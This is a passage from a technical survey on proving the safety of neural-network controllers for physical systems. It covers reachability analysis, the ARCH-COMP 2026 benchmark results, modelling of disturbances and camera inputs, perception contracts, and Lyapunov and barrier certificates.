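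With n state variables, that version runs CROWN 2n times per integration step, once for each face of the box. A compromise is to run CROWN once for the whole box and substitute each face into the resulting linear bounds. In the example, slope 1/2 gives π(x) ≤ r/2 − x, so the upper end moves inwards at the rate r/2, half the true rate. All these versions still represent the set as a box, so they suffer from the wrapping effect when the plant rotates the state.

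### Several steps at once

Another way to preserve dependence is to analyse several decisions together. FABRIC (Akinwande and colleagues, 2026) encodes each block of consecutive steps as a single mixed-integer program. The variables for the state after the first step also appear in the constraints for the second, so each action stays linked to the state that produced it. The tool computes a box only at the end of each block.

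Boxing less often can reduce the error, as the rotating square shows. Each boxing widens the square by at most a factor of √2, however far it has turned. Over 50 steps of 45 degrees, boxing after every step makes the result 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times too wide, while boxing after every ten steps makes it at most 5.7 times too wide. But each step between boxings adds another copy of the network to the program that must be solved. With 100 neurons, a block of ten steps can contain 1,000 on-off variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with their number. For a model car with 50 decisions, Akinwande and colleagues used blocks of at most ten steps.

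FABRIC also works backwards from the unsafe set. It computes an over-approximation of all states from which the system might become unsafe within the last few steps, and checks that the forward set doesn't overlap with it. Each analysis then covers fewer steps, so it accumulates less error.

Suppose the unsafe states in the running example are those with |x| ≥ 4 and the horizon is four steps. Plain intervals give radii of 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06, so the proof fails at the last step. But the state halves at each step, so it can be unsafe at step four only if |x| ≥ 8 at step three. The forward set at step three has a radius of only 3.38 and contains no such state, which completes the proof.

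Going backwards is usually harder than this, because the tool starts without tight bounds on the earlier states. It has to begin with the whole region where the system might operate, compute a box of possible predecessors, and repeat the computation inside that box. On a model of a rigid body that controls its attitude, this refinement cut the box's volume by a factor of about 200 but took between 4 and 15 times as long.

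The times for proving safety with the largest of three controllers on each system were:

| System | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3 s | 9 s |
| Unicycle (the model car) | 2,928 s | 409 s |
| Attitude control | 7,223 s | 4,182 s |

Backward analysis therefore saves time only when the forward problem is hard. Proving that the system also reaches its goal requires a separate backward run, because the tool must then find states that are certain to reach the goal, whereas one forward run covers both claims. When both claims are included, FABRIC is still faster on the unicycle, at 793 seconds, but on attitude control it takes 14,841 seconds, twice as long as forward analysis alone.

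Tools that propagate sets are much faster. Three of them proved ARCH-COMP's attitude benchmark over 30 decisions in 3 to 7 seconds, whereas FABRIC needed more than an hour for 10 decisions. The comparison is rough because the controllers differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred. Handling the network exactly is worth the extra time mainly where set propagation fails.

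### Splitting the initial set

When a tool's sets still grow too much, its user can divide the initial set and follow each part separately, so that errors start from smaller sets. Dutta and colleagues say their method may need this when the initial set is too large for a simple polynomial to fit the network well, or when trajectories move apart before they come together again.

The number of parts a proof needs depends strongly on the method. With linear bounds, the two parts created by the cut at zero in the previous section are enough for the running example. The state never changes sign, so the bounds are exact at all ten steps. Plain intervals gain much less from splitting, because the width of every part still grows by half at each step. With them, proving that the state stays in [−1, 1] for ten steps takes 58 equal parts. Six independent copies of the system, each split the same way,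 need 2⁶ = 64 parts with linear bounds and 58⁶, or about 38 billion, with plain intervals.

Splitting the uncertain set into smaller parts makes the analysis less conservative but takes more computation, and each added uncertain dimension increases the computation needed for the same improvement. The parts are independent, so they can be analyzed in parallel, but the tool has to follow each one over the entire horizon.

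### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers compares verification tools on shared problems. Sasaki and colleagues report its eighth edition, in which four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax, which builds on the method of Jafarpour and colleagues. Each could attempt 12 benchmarks. All tools ran on the same server, and their developers chose the settings for each benchmark. The networks are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

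The table gives running times in seconds for eight problems. Where a team reported splitting the initial set, the number of parts is in brackets. The table leaves out immrax, which analyses slightly different systems because it models the network as acting continuously.

| Problem | State variables | Decisions | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
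| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 (12) |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result listed | unknown |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | no result listed |

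The quadrotor must rise to about one metre and stay within 6 centimetres of that height. Its three position and three velocity coordinates can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. CORA proves this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach takes about 100 times as long and cuts the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 parts. JuliaReach succeeds only when each of the six ranges is 100 times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

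In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that the sets CORA computed for a quadrotor of this kind failed to contain simulated trajectories, so they were not over-approximations. A proof from a later version of CORA would therefore leave some doubt on its own. CROWN-Reach returned the same verdict using different methods and code, which makes an error much less likely.

On the double pendulum the order is reversed. The inverted pendulum has two rods, the second mounted on the end of the first. Their angles from the upright position and their angular velocities all start between 1 and 1.3, and must stay within given limits for one second. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without a verdict. CROWN-Reach proved the claim in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in about 14 minutes. JuliaReach used only a third as many parts as CROWN-Reach, so its sets were probably tighter on each one, but each part took far longer.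 CORA might have succeeded with more splitting, a technique its developers used on another benchmark in the same competition.

An "unknown" for the quadrotor or the double pendulum reflects the tool and its settings, because another tool found a proof. The number of state variables does not reliably predict difficulty. Two tools solved the quadrotor problem, which has twelve, but none of the tools that reported a result solved the docking problem, which has four.

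### Two problems without a full proof

In the docking problem a spacecraft approaches another one, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as the distance shrinks:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance (in metres and seconds).

The plant is linear, and simulations show no violation. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, which is unique in the competition, but that can't be the whole explanation. CORA's computed range of positions exploded over time, and that growth doesn't depend on how the speed limit is written. Wang and colleagues had also reported proofs of the same speed limit with three tools, over 120 decisions, for a smaller controller and a much smaller initial set.

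A more likely obstacle is the small margin between the spacecraft's starting speed and the speed limit. In the competition, the spacecraft can start 70 metres away along each axis, a straight-line distance of 99 metres, moving at 0.28 m/s along each axis. Its speed is then 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, which leaves a margin of 0.007 m/s. A thrust error of 0.1 newtons, applied to this 12-kilogram craft for one second, changes its speed by 0.008 m/s, more than the margin. In the earlier version, the starting margin was about 0.075 m/s, ten times as large. JuliaReach also verifies the competition's problem when the range of starting velocities is halved, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 m/s.

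CartPole is hard for a different reason, which is that errors can compound over many decisions. The controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions over the 10-second horizon. If forgetting and relaxation widened the computed set by an extra 1 percent at each decision, the set would be 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 decisions and 145 times as wide after 500. The specification also requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity to stay within 0.001 of zero between 8 and 10 seconds, although position and angle can start as far away as 0.1. The tool's accumulated error must therefore level off below 0.001.

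CORA proves this only for the reduced initial set from the first section, with each side cut to 40 percent. No one has determined whether the controller is safe from the whole initial set, so it is unknown how much of the failure is due to the tools.

Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 benchmarks and the hardware from 2025. Almost no verdict changed, but speed improved notably. After JuliaReach's developers reworked the software libraries for Taylor models, its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA.

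## How an uncertain environment enters the proof

In most of the ARCH-COMP problems in the previous section, only the starting state is uncertain. Controllers outside a benchmark may also face gusts, changing loads, unpredictable drivers and rain that degrades camera images. A proof that covers these needs more "for every" quantifiers, and each one adds possibilities that the verifier has to enclose.

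### Disturbances and sensor errors

A disturbance can take a new value at every step, and the proof must hold for every sequence of values. With a disturbance w of at most 0.1 per step, the running example becomes

x⁺ = x + 0.5·π(x) + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If the state lies in [−r, r], the next state lies within ±(0.5r + 0.1). The reachable set, which shrank towards zero without the disturbance, now shrinks only until r = 0.5r + 0.1, leaving a permanent band of ±0.2. Linear bounds with slope 1/2 raise the factor from 0.5 to 0.75, so the band that can be proved is ±0.4. With interval arithmetic the factor is 1.5, so the computed set keeps growing and gives no band.

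These calculations account for the disturbance exactly, so all of the excess still comes from relaxing the network with linear bounds. Without a disturbance, that error fades as the set shrinks, but a disturbance keeps the computed band twice as wide as the true band forever.

Splitting the initial set also stops helping. In the undisturbed example the state never changes sign, so one cut at zero makes both neurons stable at every step. With the disturbance, the half that starts in [0, 1] spreads to [−0.1, 0.6] after one step. Both neurons are then unstable again, and the bounds for this half eventually settle at ±0.4 too. The verifier can cut at zero before every step, but unless it merges the pieces, their number doubles each time and reaches 1,024 at the tenth step. Merging loses no precision with a single state variable, but with several it means enclosing the pieces in a simpler shape,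 which brings back the wrapping effect.

A sensor error reaches the plant through the network. Suppose the controller receives x + v instead of x, with |v| ≤ 0.1. Then x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5v, and the true long-run band is ±0.1. The verifier has to relax the network over the wider range ±(r + 0.1). With slope 1/2, this gives a radius of 0.75r + 0.075 after each step and a long-run band of ±0.3. The computed band is three times as wide as the true one, compared with twice as wide for a disturbance of the same size.

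### Unknown parameters

An unknown parameter, such as the mass of a loaded truck, has a single value for the whole run, and the claim must hold for every value in a range. A verifier can represent the mass as an extra state variable that stays constant, so that every step in a run uses the same mass. This adds a dimension and usually another nonlinear term, since acceleration is force divided by mass.

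The alternative, treating the parameter as a disturbance that may vary, is sound but can give very loose bounds. Suppose the controller in the running example acted three times as strongly, so that x⁺ = x + 1.5·π(x) + w = −0.5x + w. The state then overshoots zero at every step. If w is constant, the state settles at 2w/3, which is at most 0.067 from zero. If w switches sign at every step, it can reinforce each overshoot and drive the state to 0.2, three times as far.

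Replacing a varying disturbance with a constant one is unsound, because a proof for constant disturbances doesn't cover varying ones. In the unicycle problem of ARCH-COMP, a model car's acceleration has an error between −0.0001 and 0.0001. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach models this error as a constant of unknown value. The choice probably matters little here, because an error this small can change the speed by at most 0.001 over the problem's ten seconds, and the target set allows speeds from −0.3 to 0.3. With larger errors, the choice could change the verification result.

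### Timing

In the same competition, whether a property held depended on the assumption about timing. The single pendulum's controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command in between. For this controller, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the pendulum's angle stays between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The tool immrax instead analyses a controller that acts continuously. The property is false for that controller, because a pendulum starting from one corner of the initial set is still outside the range at 0.5 seconds.

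Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different systems, neither of which exactly matches the real one. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that most real controllers run at a fixed rate with slight fluctuations. When such a small change in timing can reverse the verdict, the uncertainty set should include the interval between decisions.

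### Uncertainties that belong together

The simplest uncertainty set is a box, with a separate range for each uncertain quantity. A box treats the quantities as independent, even when they have a common cause.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s, and the road surface alone determines how hard a car can brake, from 4 m/s² when wet to 8 m/s² when dry. The stopping distance v²/(2B) is 112.5 m on a wet road and 56.25 m on a dry one. Both cars are on the same road, so they need the same distance, apart from the rear driver's reaction time. But a proof that lets the two braking limits vary independently must also cover the case where the front car brakes on a dry road and the rear car on a wet one, which adds about 56 m to the required gap even though this case can't occur.

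Similarly, if fog is an independent disturbance at every time step, the proof has to cover weather that changes completely between one camera frame and the next.

A verifier can avoid such cases by expressing both braking strengths through one shared unknown, as a zonotope does. This makes the set smaller but assumes that the two strengths vary together. If one car has worn tyres, the strengths differ and the proof no longer applies.

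### Other agents' choices

Other people and machines don't follow a formula, so a cautious proof covers everything they might do. The possibilities multiply quickly in VerticalCAS, another ARCH-COMP benchmark. Two aircraft approach each other, and a network advises one pilot once a second, for example to climb or not to descend. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the vertical separation must exceed 100 feet at each of ten steps.

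After a "clear of conflict" advisory, the pilot may accelerate upwards or downwards at an eighth of gravity, or not accelerate at all. Several other advisories allow three accelerations, while the strongest allow only one. Over ten steps, there are therefore up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of choices.

A tool could replace the three options with the whole interval between them and follow a single set, but that set widens fast. While "clear of conflict" is in force, the pilot's choices alone can shift the altitude by 8 feet either way within two seconds, and the aircraft starts with only about 30 feet to spare. A wide set of altitudes can also lead to more than one possible next advisory. The tool must then follow each one separately, because the system uses a different network after each advisory.

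The benchmark therefore lets tools fix the pilot's behaviour. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed one pilot who always takes the middle option and one who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach analysed only the first. The verdicts for the four initial climb rates, where a negative rate means descent, were:

| Initial climb rate | Middle option | Option that moves closer |
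|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

The full specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make, so one unsafe pilot is enough to refute it. It is therefore false for the last three climb rates. It remains unproved for −19.5 ft/s, because moving closer at every step isn't necessarily the most dangerous behaviour over ten steps. An early approach may trigger a stronger advisory sooner. Fixing the pilot's choices is a quick way to find violations, but it can't prove safety for every pilot.

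In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) verified ACAS Xu in a loop with two aircraft. They assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, keeps a constant heading and speed, which removes its choices from the proof. They also assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the controller uses only five of its 45 networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Even so, the analysis took about 12 days on 24 processor cores. It divided the starting situations into 198,764 boxes, split the difficult ones further, and proved safety for 90.3 percent of the total. The proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns. If the intruder could choose among the same five turn rates as the equipped aircraft once a second, there would be about 95 trillion possible sequences over the 20-second horizon.

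### Replacing the camera with a network

For a controller that steers by camera, the proof should cover every image that the camera might deliver in a given state, but nobody knows how to specify that set. A verifier can allow each pixel to change slightly. This condition is precise but leaves out skid marks and changes in lighting. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) proposes training a second network to stand in for the camera.

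They used a conditional generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns the state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for recorded ones. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network that maps the state and the latent variables to a command. The claim "for every image" then becomes "for every value of the latent variables in a box".

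The test case was an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. Its state is its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Two latent variables represent how images taken at the same state can differ, such as in how much of a centre-line dash is visible. The controller uses 8-by-16-pixel images, so the generator replaces 128 uncertain pixels with two uncertain numbers.

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is small enough. When the aircraft started with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the computed set of reachable states shrank within 16 seconds to a region near the centre line and stayed there.

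These results are for a controller that acts once a second. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis at higher rates, they could prove less:

| Decisions per second | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

More frequent decisions usually improve control, so the decline must come from the analysis. After every step, the method rounds the reachable set up to whole cells, which are about 17 cm wide. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves less than 1 cm sideways in a hundredth of a second. Even this small shift makes the set touch the next cell, so the method must allow for a sideways move of a whole cell.

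ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this by modelling the controller as acting continuously, with a linear formula and an error margin for each cell. That gave a safe region of 84 percent, which is promising but not yet proven, because existing verifiers could neither confirm nor refute the error margins for about 80 percent of the cells. The verifiers refuted the margins for a few other cells, and when the margins were increased by 10 percent, the safe region was 83 percent.

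### From taxiing to emergency braking

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the excess in the original taxiing analysis to bounding the steering angle separately from the state and rounding to cells after every step. They appended the plant's equations to the network and chained several steps together before rounding. The original method's final set was 175 percent larger than theirs.

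They also introduced a harder problem, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. The controller makes 20 decisions per second, and the generator produces images with 24 times as many values as the taxiing images. The original method could not prove that any state was safe.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has since settled the greyscale version completely. The table shows results for 10,000 cells, each covering a small range of distances and speeds. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.

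| Analysis | Images | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | greyscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | greyscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards from the collision was the most productive technique and settled 3,774 of the greyscale cells. About 1,030 of the 1,043 GPU-hours went to cells that the earlier analysis had left undecided. In the colour version, the tool has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

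The colour version replaces the GAN with a world model, a network that generates observations of an environment and that some general AI agents also use. The world model's latent variables are physical quantities, each with its own interval, so the box these intervals form describes a range of physical conditions. A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather a box of them covers.

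The world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier colour GAN, whose verification problem was too large for the graphics processor's memory. The world model is also more faithful. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, it scored 0.82 on frames it had not seen in training, while the colour GAN scored 0.49. The greyscale GAN, which is used in the only braking problem with a complete answer, scored 0.45, the lowest of all the generators compared.

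In the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the network that the controller uses to estimate distance. The original is an attention network with 1.73 million parameters, and the replacement is a convolutional network with 98,000. In 10 GPU-hours, the tool verified 120 cells with the smaller network and 10 with the original. But the smaller network's distance estimates are off by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the original.

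The colour proof also treats the conditions at different time steps as independent. During training, the physical conditions stayed the same throughout each drive. In the proof, they may take any value in the box at every step, so the lighting may change 20 times a second. A car that is safe under these changes is also safe under steady light, but allowing them may make some cells harder to prove.

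Other recent work models the camera differently. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) requires the model to match the camera only in what the controller responds to. This is easier than matching every pixel, but the model produces one image per state, so it leaves out changes in weather and light. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a reconstruction of a real place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, and bounds each pixel's value over a range of camera positions. The renderer has to draw the blobs in order of depth, but several orders are possible when the camera position is uncertain, and merging them makes the bounds very loose. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) also uses a GAN, but makes part of the guarantee probabilistic to keep the computation feasible.

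### Too wide or too narrow

A proof that assumes a narrow uncertainty set may not apply to the real environment, but widening the set may leave the verifier unable to find a proof.

In the running example, suppose the state must stay in [−1, 1]. The loop tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5, but linear bounds with slope 1/2 can prove safety only up to 0.25. If the real disturbances reach 0.3, a user who includes them gets no proof, although the system is safe. A user who assumes a limit of 0.2 gets a proof, but it rests on a false assumption. If disturbances can reach 0.6, no method can prove safety, because the system is unsafe. Similarly, no controller can guarantee a safe distance if the car ahead may stop dead at any moment and the following distance is too short.

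When the controller uses a camera, the user can't tell which mistake they are making, because nobody knows the true set of images. The generator may omit images that occur in reality, so the proof doesn't cover them, or it may produce images that no camera would take, which can prevent a proof for a safe controller. Katz and colleagues noticed such artefacts when their latent variables were near the limits of ±1, so they cut the range to ±0.8. This probably made the set more realistic, but the guarantee now covers only the smaller range.

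Katz and colleagues also measured how well the generator covers its training images. For each one, a verifier finds the closest image that the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. The test exposed a generator that left out large parts of the centre line. But it can only detect gaps relative to the collected images, and all 10,000 came from a simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of a single runway. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

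Better generators reduce the mismatch but don't remove it. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their world models on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee connects these models to the camera they replace.

### Perception contracts

One reply to the dilemma is to leave the images out of the proof. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract, which specifies for each state x a set M(x) of acceptable readings. It has to meet two conditions:

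- **Conformance**: in every environment under consideration, the perception system's reading in state x lies in M(x).
- **Correctness**: if every reading lies in M(x), the closed loop never leaves a chosen safe set.

Correctness is a mathematical claim about the plant and the controller, and it does not involve images. In the running example, let y be the estimate of x that the controller receives, so that x⁺ = x − 0.5y. The next state lies in [−1, 1] exactly when y is between 2x − 2 and 2x + 2. At x = 0, the estimate may be wrong by up to 2 in either direction. At x = 1, y may be anywhere from 0 to 4, so the estimate may be up to 3 too high but only 1 too low. The errors that matter under this contract are therefore those that make the state look safer than it is.

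Conformance is a claim about the world that researchers check only against data. This check is easier than judging a generator because they compare a few estimated numbers with their true values rather than comparing sets of images. But a contract, like a camera model, can fail in a rare kind of fog that is missing from the data.

*VISION-SLS* (2026) makes a similar separation. It plans a path and a controller together, and guarantees safety if a bound on the perception error, calibrated from data, is valid. Because the bound depends on the state, the planner can steer the vehicle through places where perception works well. On a small model car with 64 distance readings from a laser scanner, the method kept every test run safe, compared with 93 percent for an earlier method.

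### Checking assumptions while the system runs

A system can also respond to uncertainty during operation. Miao and colleagues use a contract in reverse to find all the states that could have produced the current reading. The controller then acts on the riskiest of them. For example, if the camera reports a gap of 40 m but the true gap could be from 30 to 45 m, the controller brakes as if the gap were 30 m.

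Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather. The original system had violated safety in 45 scenarios. The correction kept 33 of them safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8 percent on average. They attribute the failures in the other 12 to errors in the reversed contract, which a network had learned from data and which the method assumes is correct.

A monitor can also test an assumption directly. If the running example measures its state exactly, the monitor can calculate each disturbance afterwards as w = x⁺ − 0.5x and raise an alarm if it exceeds 0.1. The alarm comes after the gust, so the system needs enough reserve to withstand it. Here, the linear bounds prove that the state settles within ±0.4, and from there even a single gust of 0.7 leaves it within ±(0.75 × 0.4 + 0.7) = ±1. The original proof covers every start in that range, so it applies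 again from the next step, provided that later gusts stay within the assumed limit of 0.1.

Clavière and colleagues suggest a monitor that needs no estimate of the disturbance. Their analysis of ACAS Xu shows which starting situations have a proof, so an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever it meets one of the remaining 9.7 percent. In most of these, the intruder approaches from the front left or front right. The switch improves safety only if the backup controller can handle the same encounters, which would have to be proved separately.

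## Certificates and value functions instead of step-by-step sets

Most of the methods so far propagate a set of states forward in time, and the overestimate at each step carries over to the next. Certificates and value functions avoid this. A certificate is a function of the state that must change in a given direction at every step, so checking one step from every state in a region covers all later steps. A value function gives, for each state, the closest the system can come to danger from there.

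### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle, and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step. For a closed loop x⁺ = g(x) with its equilibrium at zero, the conditions are:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Applying the second condition at each step gives V(xₜ) ≤ (1 − κ)^t·V(x₀). The right-hand side tends to zero, so the state converges to the equilibrium. In the running example, V(x) = |x| meets both conditions with κ = 0.5.

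The second condition usually holds only near the equilibrium, because a motor with limited torque can't recover from every state. The proof then needs a region that the system cannot leave. A sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) < ρ for some number ρ, is such a region if the conditions hold on it, because V never rises there. Every such set lies inside the region of attraction, which is the set of all starting states from which the system converges.

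Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN accounts for disturbances by adding a term to the decrease condition, which becomes V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) measures the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If V starts at or below ν/κ, it stays there, because at that level the guaranteed decrease κV equals the largest possible increase ν. In the running example, where |w| ≤ 0.1, the state stays within ±0.2 with κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.1. This is the true band, whereas linear bounds applied step by step gave ±0.4.

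### Barrier functions

A barrier function proves safety without proving convergence. It is a function h that is zero or positive on a chosen safe set and negative outside it. If the plant moves in continuous time with ẋ = f(x), the condition on the safe set is

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −α·h(x), for some α > 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes along the motion. The reserve h may shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

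The cruise-control condition from the first section, 2Bp ≥ v², gives the barrier function h = 2Bp − v². Suppose the car ahead holds its speed, the rear car approaches it at speed v, and the network brakes at b, where B is the strongest braking. Then h changes at the rate −2v(B − b), and the barrier condition becomes

B − b ≤ αh/(2v).

With B = 5 m/s², v = 10 m/s and α = 0.1 per second, braking at 0.5 m/s² is enough at a gap of 100 m. At 20 m the network must brake at 4.5 m/s², and at 10 m it must brake fully. The verifier must show that the network's command meets this inequality in every safe state.

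### One bounding problem over a box

Neural network verifiers work on boxes, while sublevel sets are usually curved. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, therefore choose a box around the equilibrium and verify the following for every x in it:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) lies in the box.

States outside the sublevel set satisfy the first part, so nothing more is required of them. Every other state in the box moves to another state in the box with a lower V. The claim covers only one step. The controller, the plant and V form a single function, which a verifier can bound with the branch-and-bound methods described earlier.

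Very loose bounds can be enough for such a check, even the plain intervals that made the running example appear to diverge when carried from step to step. On a piece [a, b] with a > 0, these intervals bound the next state by b − a/2, which is less than a whenever b < 1.5a. Twelve such pieces cover the states from 0.01 to 1, and another twelve cover the negative side. Checking these 24 pieces proves that |x| falls at every step until it is below 0.01. From there the next state is at most 0.015 in magnitude, so the state stays within ±0.015 forever. The step-by-step analysis needed 58 pieces to cover ten steps.

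Verification is difficult at the equilibrium because V and its change are both zero there, so any relaxation error breaks the inequality. On a piece [−s, s], linear bounds with slope 1/2 place the next state within 0.5x ± s/4, so V could appear to rise at x = 0, however small s is. Yang and colleagues adjusted the splitting so that it tends to cut at the equilibrium. Another option is to exclude a small sublevel set around the equilibrium. The proof then shows that the state enters this set and stays there, which is enough for most purposes.

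In continuous time, the verifier must also bound the gradient of V and show that the motion points inwards wherever the sublevel set touches a face of the box.

### A smaller region or no certificate

With certificates, conservativeness appears as a certified region that is smaller than the true one, or as a failure to find any certificate.

Part of the loss comes from how researchers state the problem. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box and then took the largest sublevel set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give the example of two state variables that both shrink by a tenth at each step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and the box [−1, 1]². Every starting point in the box converges, but the largest sublevel set that fits is a disc covering 79 percent of the square. The corresponding ball fills 8 percent of the box in six dimensions and 1.6 percent in eight. The new condition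 certifies the whole box. It also certified larger regions for existing networks that control a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, and since the networks were the same, the improvement must come from the proof.

For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the old condition gave no certificate because a search always found counterexamples during training. Yang and colleagues say the box probably contained states outside the region of attraction. The new condition does not apply to those states, and the proof succeeded.

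A search can also fail because the family of candidate functions is too small. A known example is the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂.

Every trajectory converges to zero, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function on the whole plane. From (1, 10), x₁ first grows to about 810 while x₂ falls to 1. From (1, k), the peak grows almost as fast as e^k, so a polynomial can't be lower at the peak than at the start for every k. The function ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² works because the logarithm cancels the exponential growth.

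Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, illustrate their method on this system, using a ReLU network as V. Such a network is linear on each of many flat-sided pieces, so evaluating V at the corners of the pieces is enough to show that it is positive. Its gradient is constant on each piece, so the only nonlinearity in the decrease condition comes from the closed loop's equations of motion. A candidate with eight neurons divided the box [−10, 10]² into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations that could guide further training. Their method lists a network's pieces more than 150 times faster than competing tools. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a given candidate is co-NP-complete, and so as hard as proving a single ReLU network safe.

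Even a valid V on this box would not prove that every start in the box converges, because the trajectory from (1, 10) leaves the box on its way. The same caution applies to *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which certifies a controller that levitates an iron ball. V decreases on a larger set than any certified sublevel set, and the paper presents this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a trajectory that starts where V decreases can leave that set before converging.

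### Certified regions since 2024

Yang and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together and verified them with α,β-CROWN. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, then used the verifier's bounds during training. They divided the box into pieces and adjusted both functions to reduce the worst violation the bounds allowed on each piece. They split a piece further if its bounds were inconclusive. After training, the verifier started from these pieces.

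The table gives verification times and the volume of each certified region as a share of the box that Shi and colleagues searched. The "state variables" include estimation errors when the controller has to estimate the state.

| System | State variables | Yang: time | Yang: region | Shi: time | Shi: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 41% | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 3.0 s | 58% |
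| Pendulum, only angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

All these networks are tiny. The controllers have two to four hidden layers of eight neurons. For the first two systems, V contains a network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons, and for the others it is quadratic. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of state variables, not the size of the network. The verifier examined 2.7 billion subproblems for the lidar quadrotor, compared with 12 for the pendulum. Without the pieces from training, the verifier had not finished after 12 hours.

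Longer training offset some of the time saved in verification. For the lidar quadrotor, training took 2 hours instead of 7.5 minutes, but the total time still fell from 9 hours to 2.8. For the quadrotor without lidar, the total time rose from 1.24 hours to 1.51. The certified region was larger in both cases.

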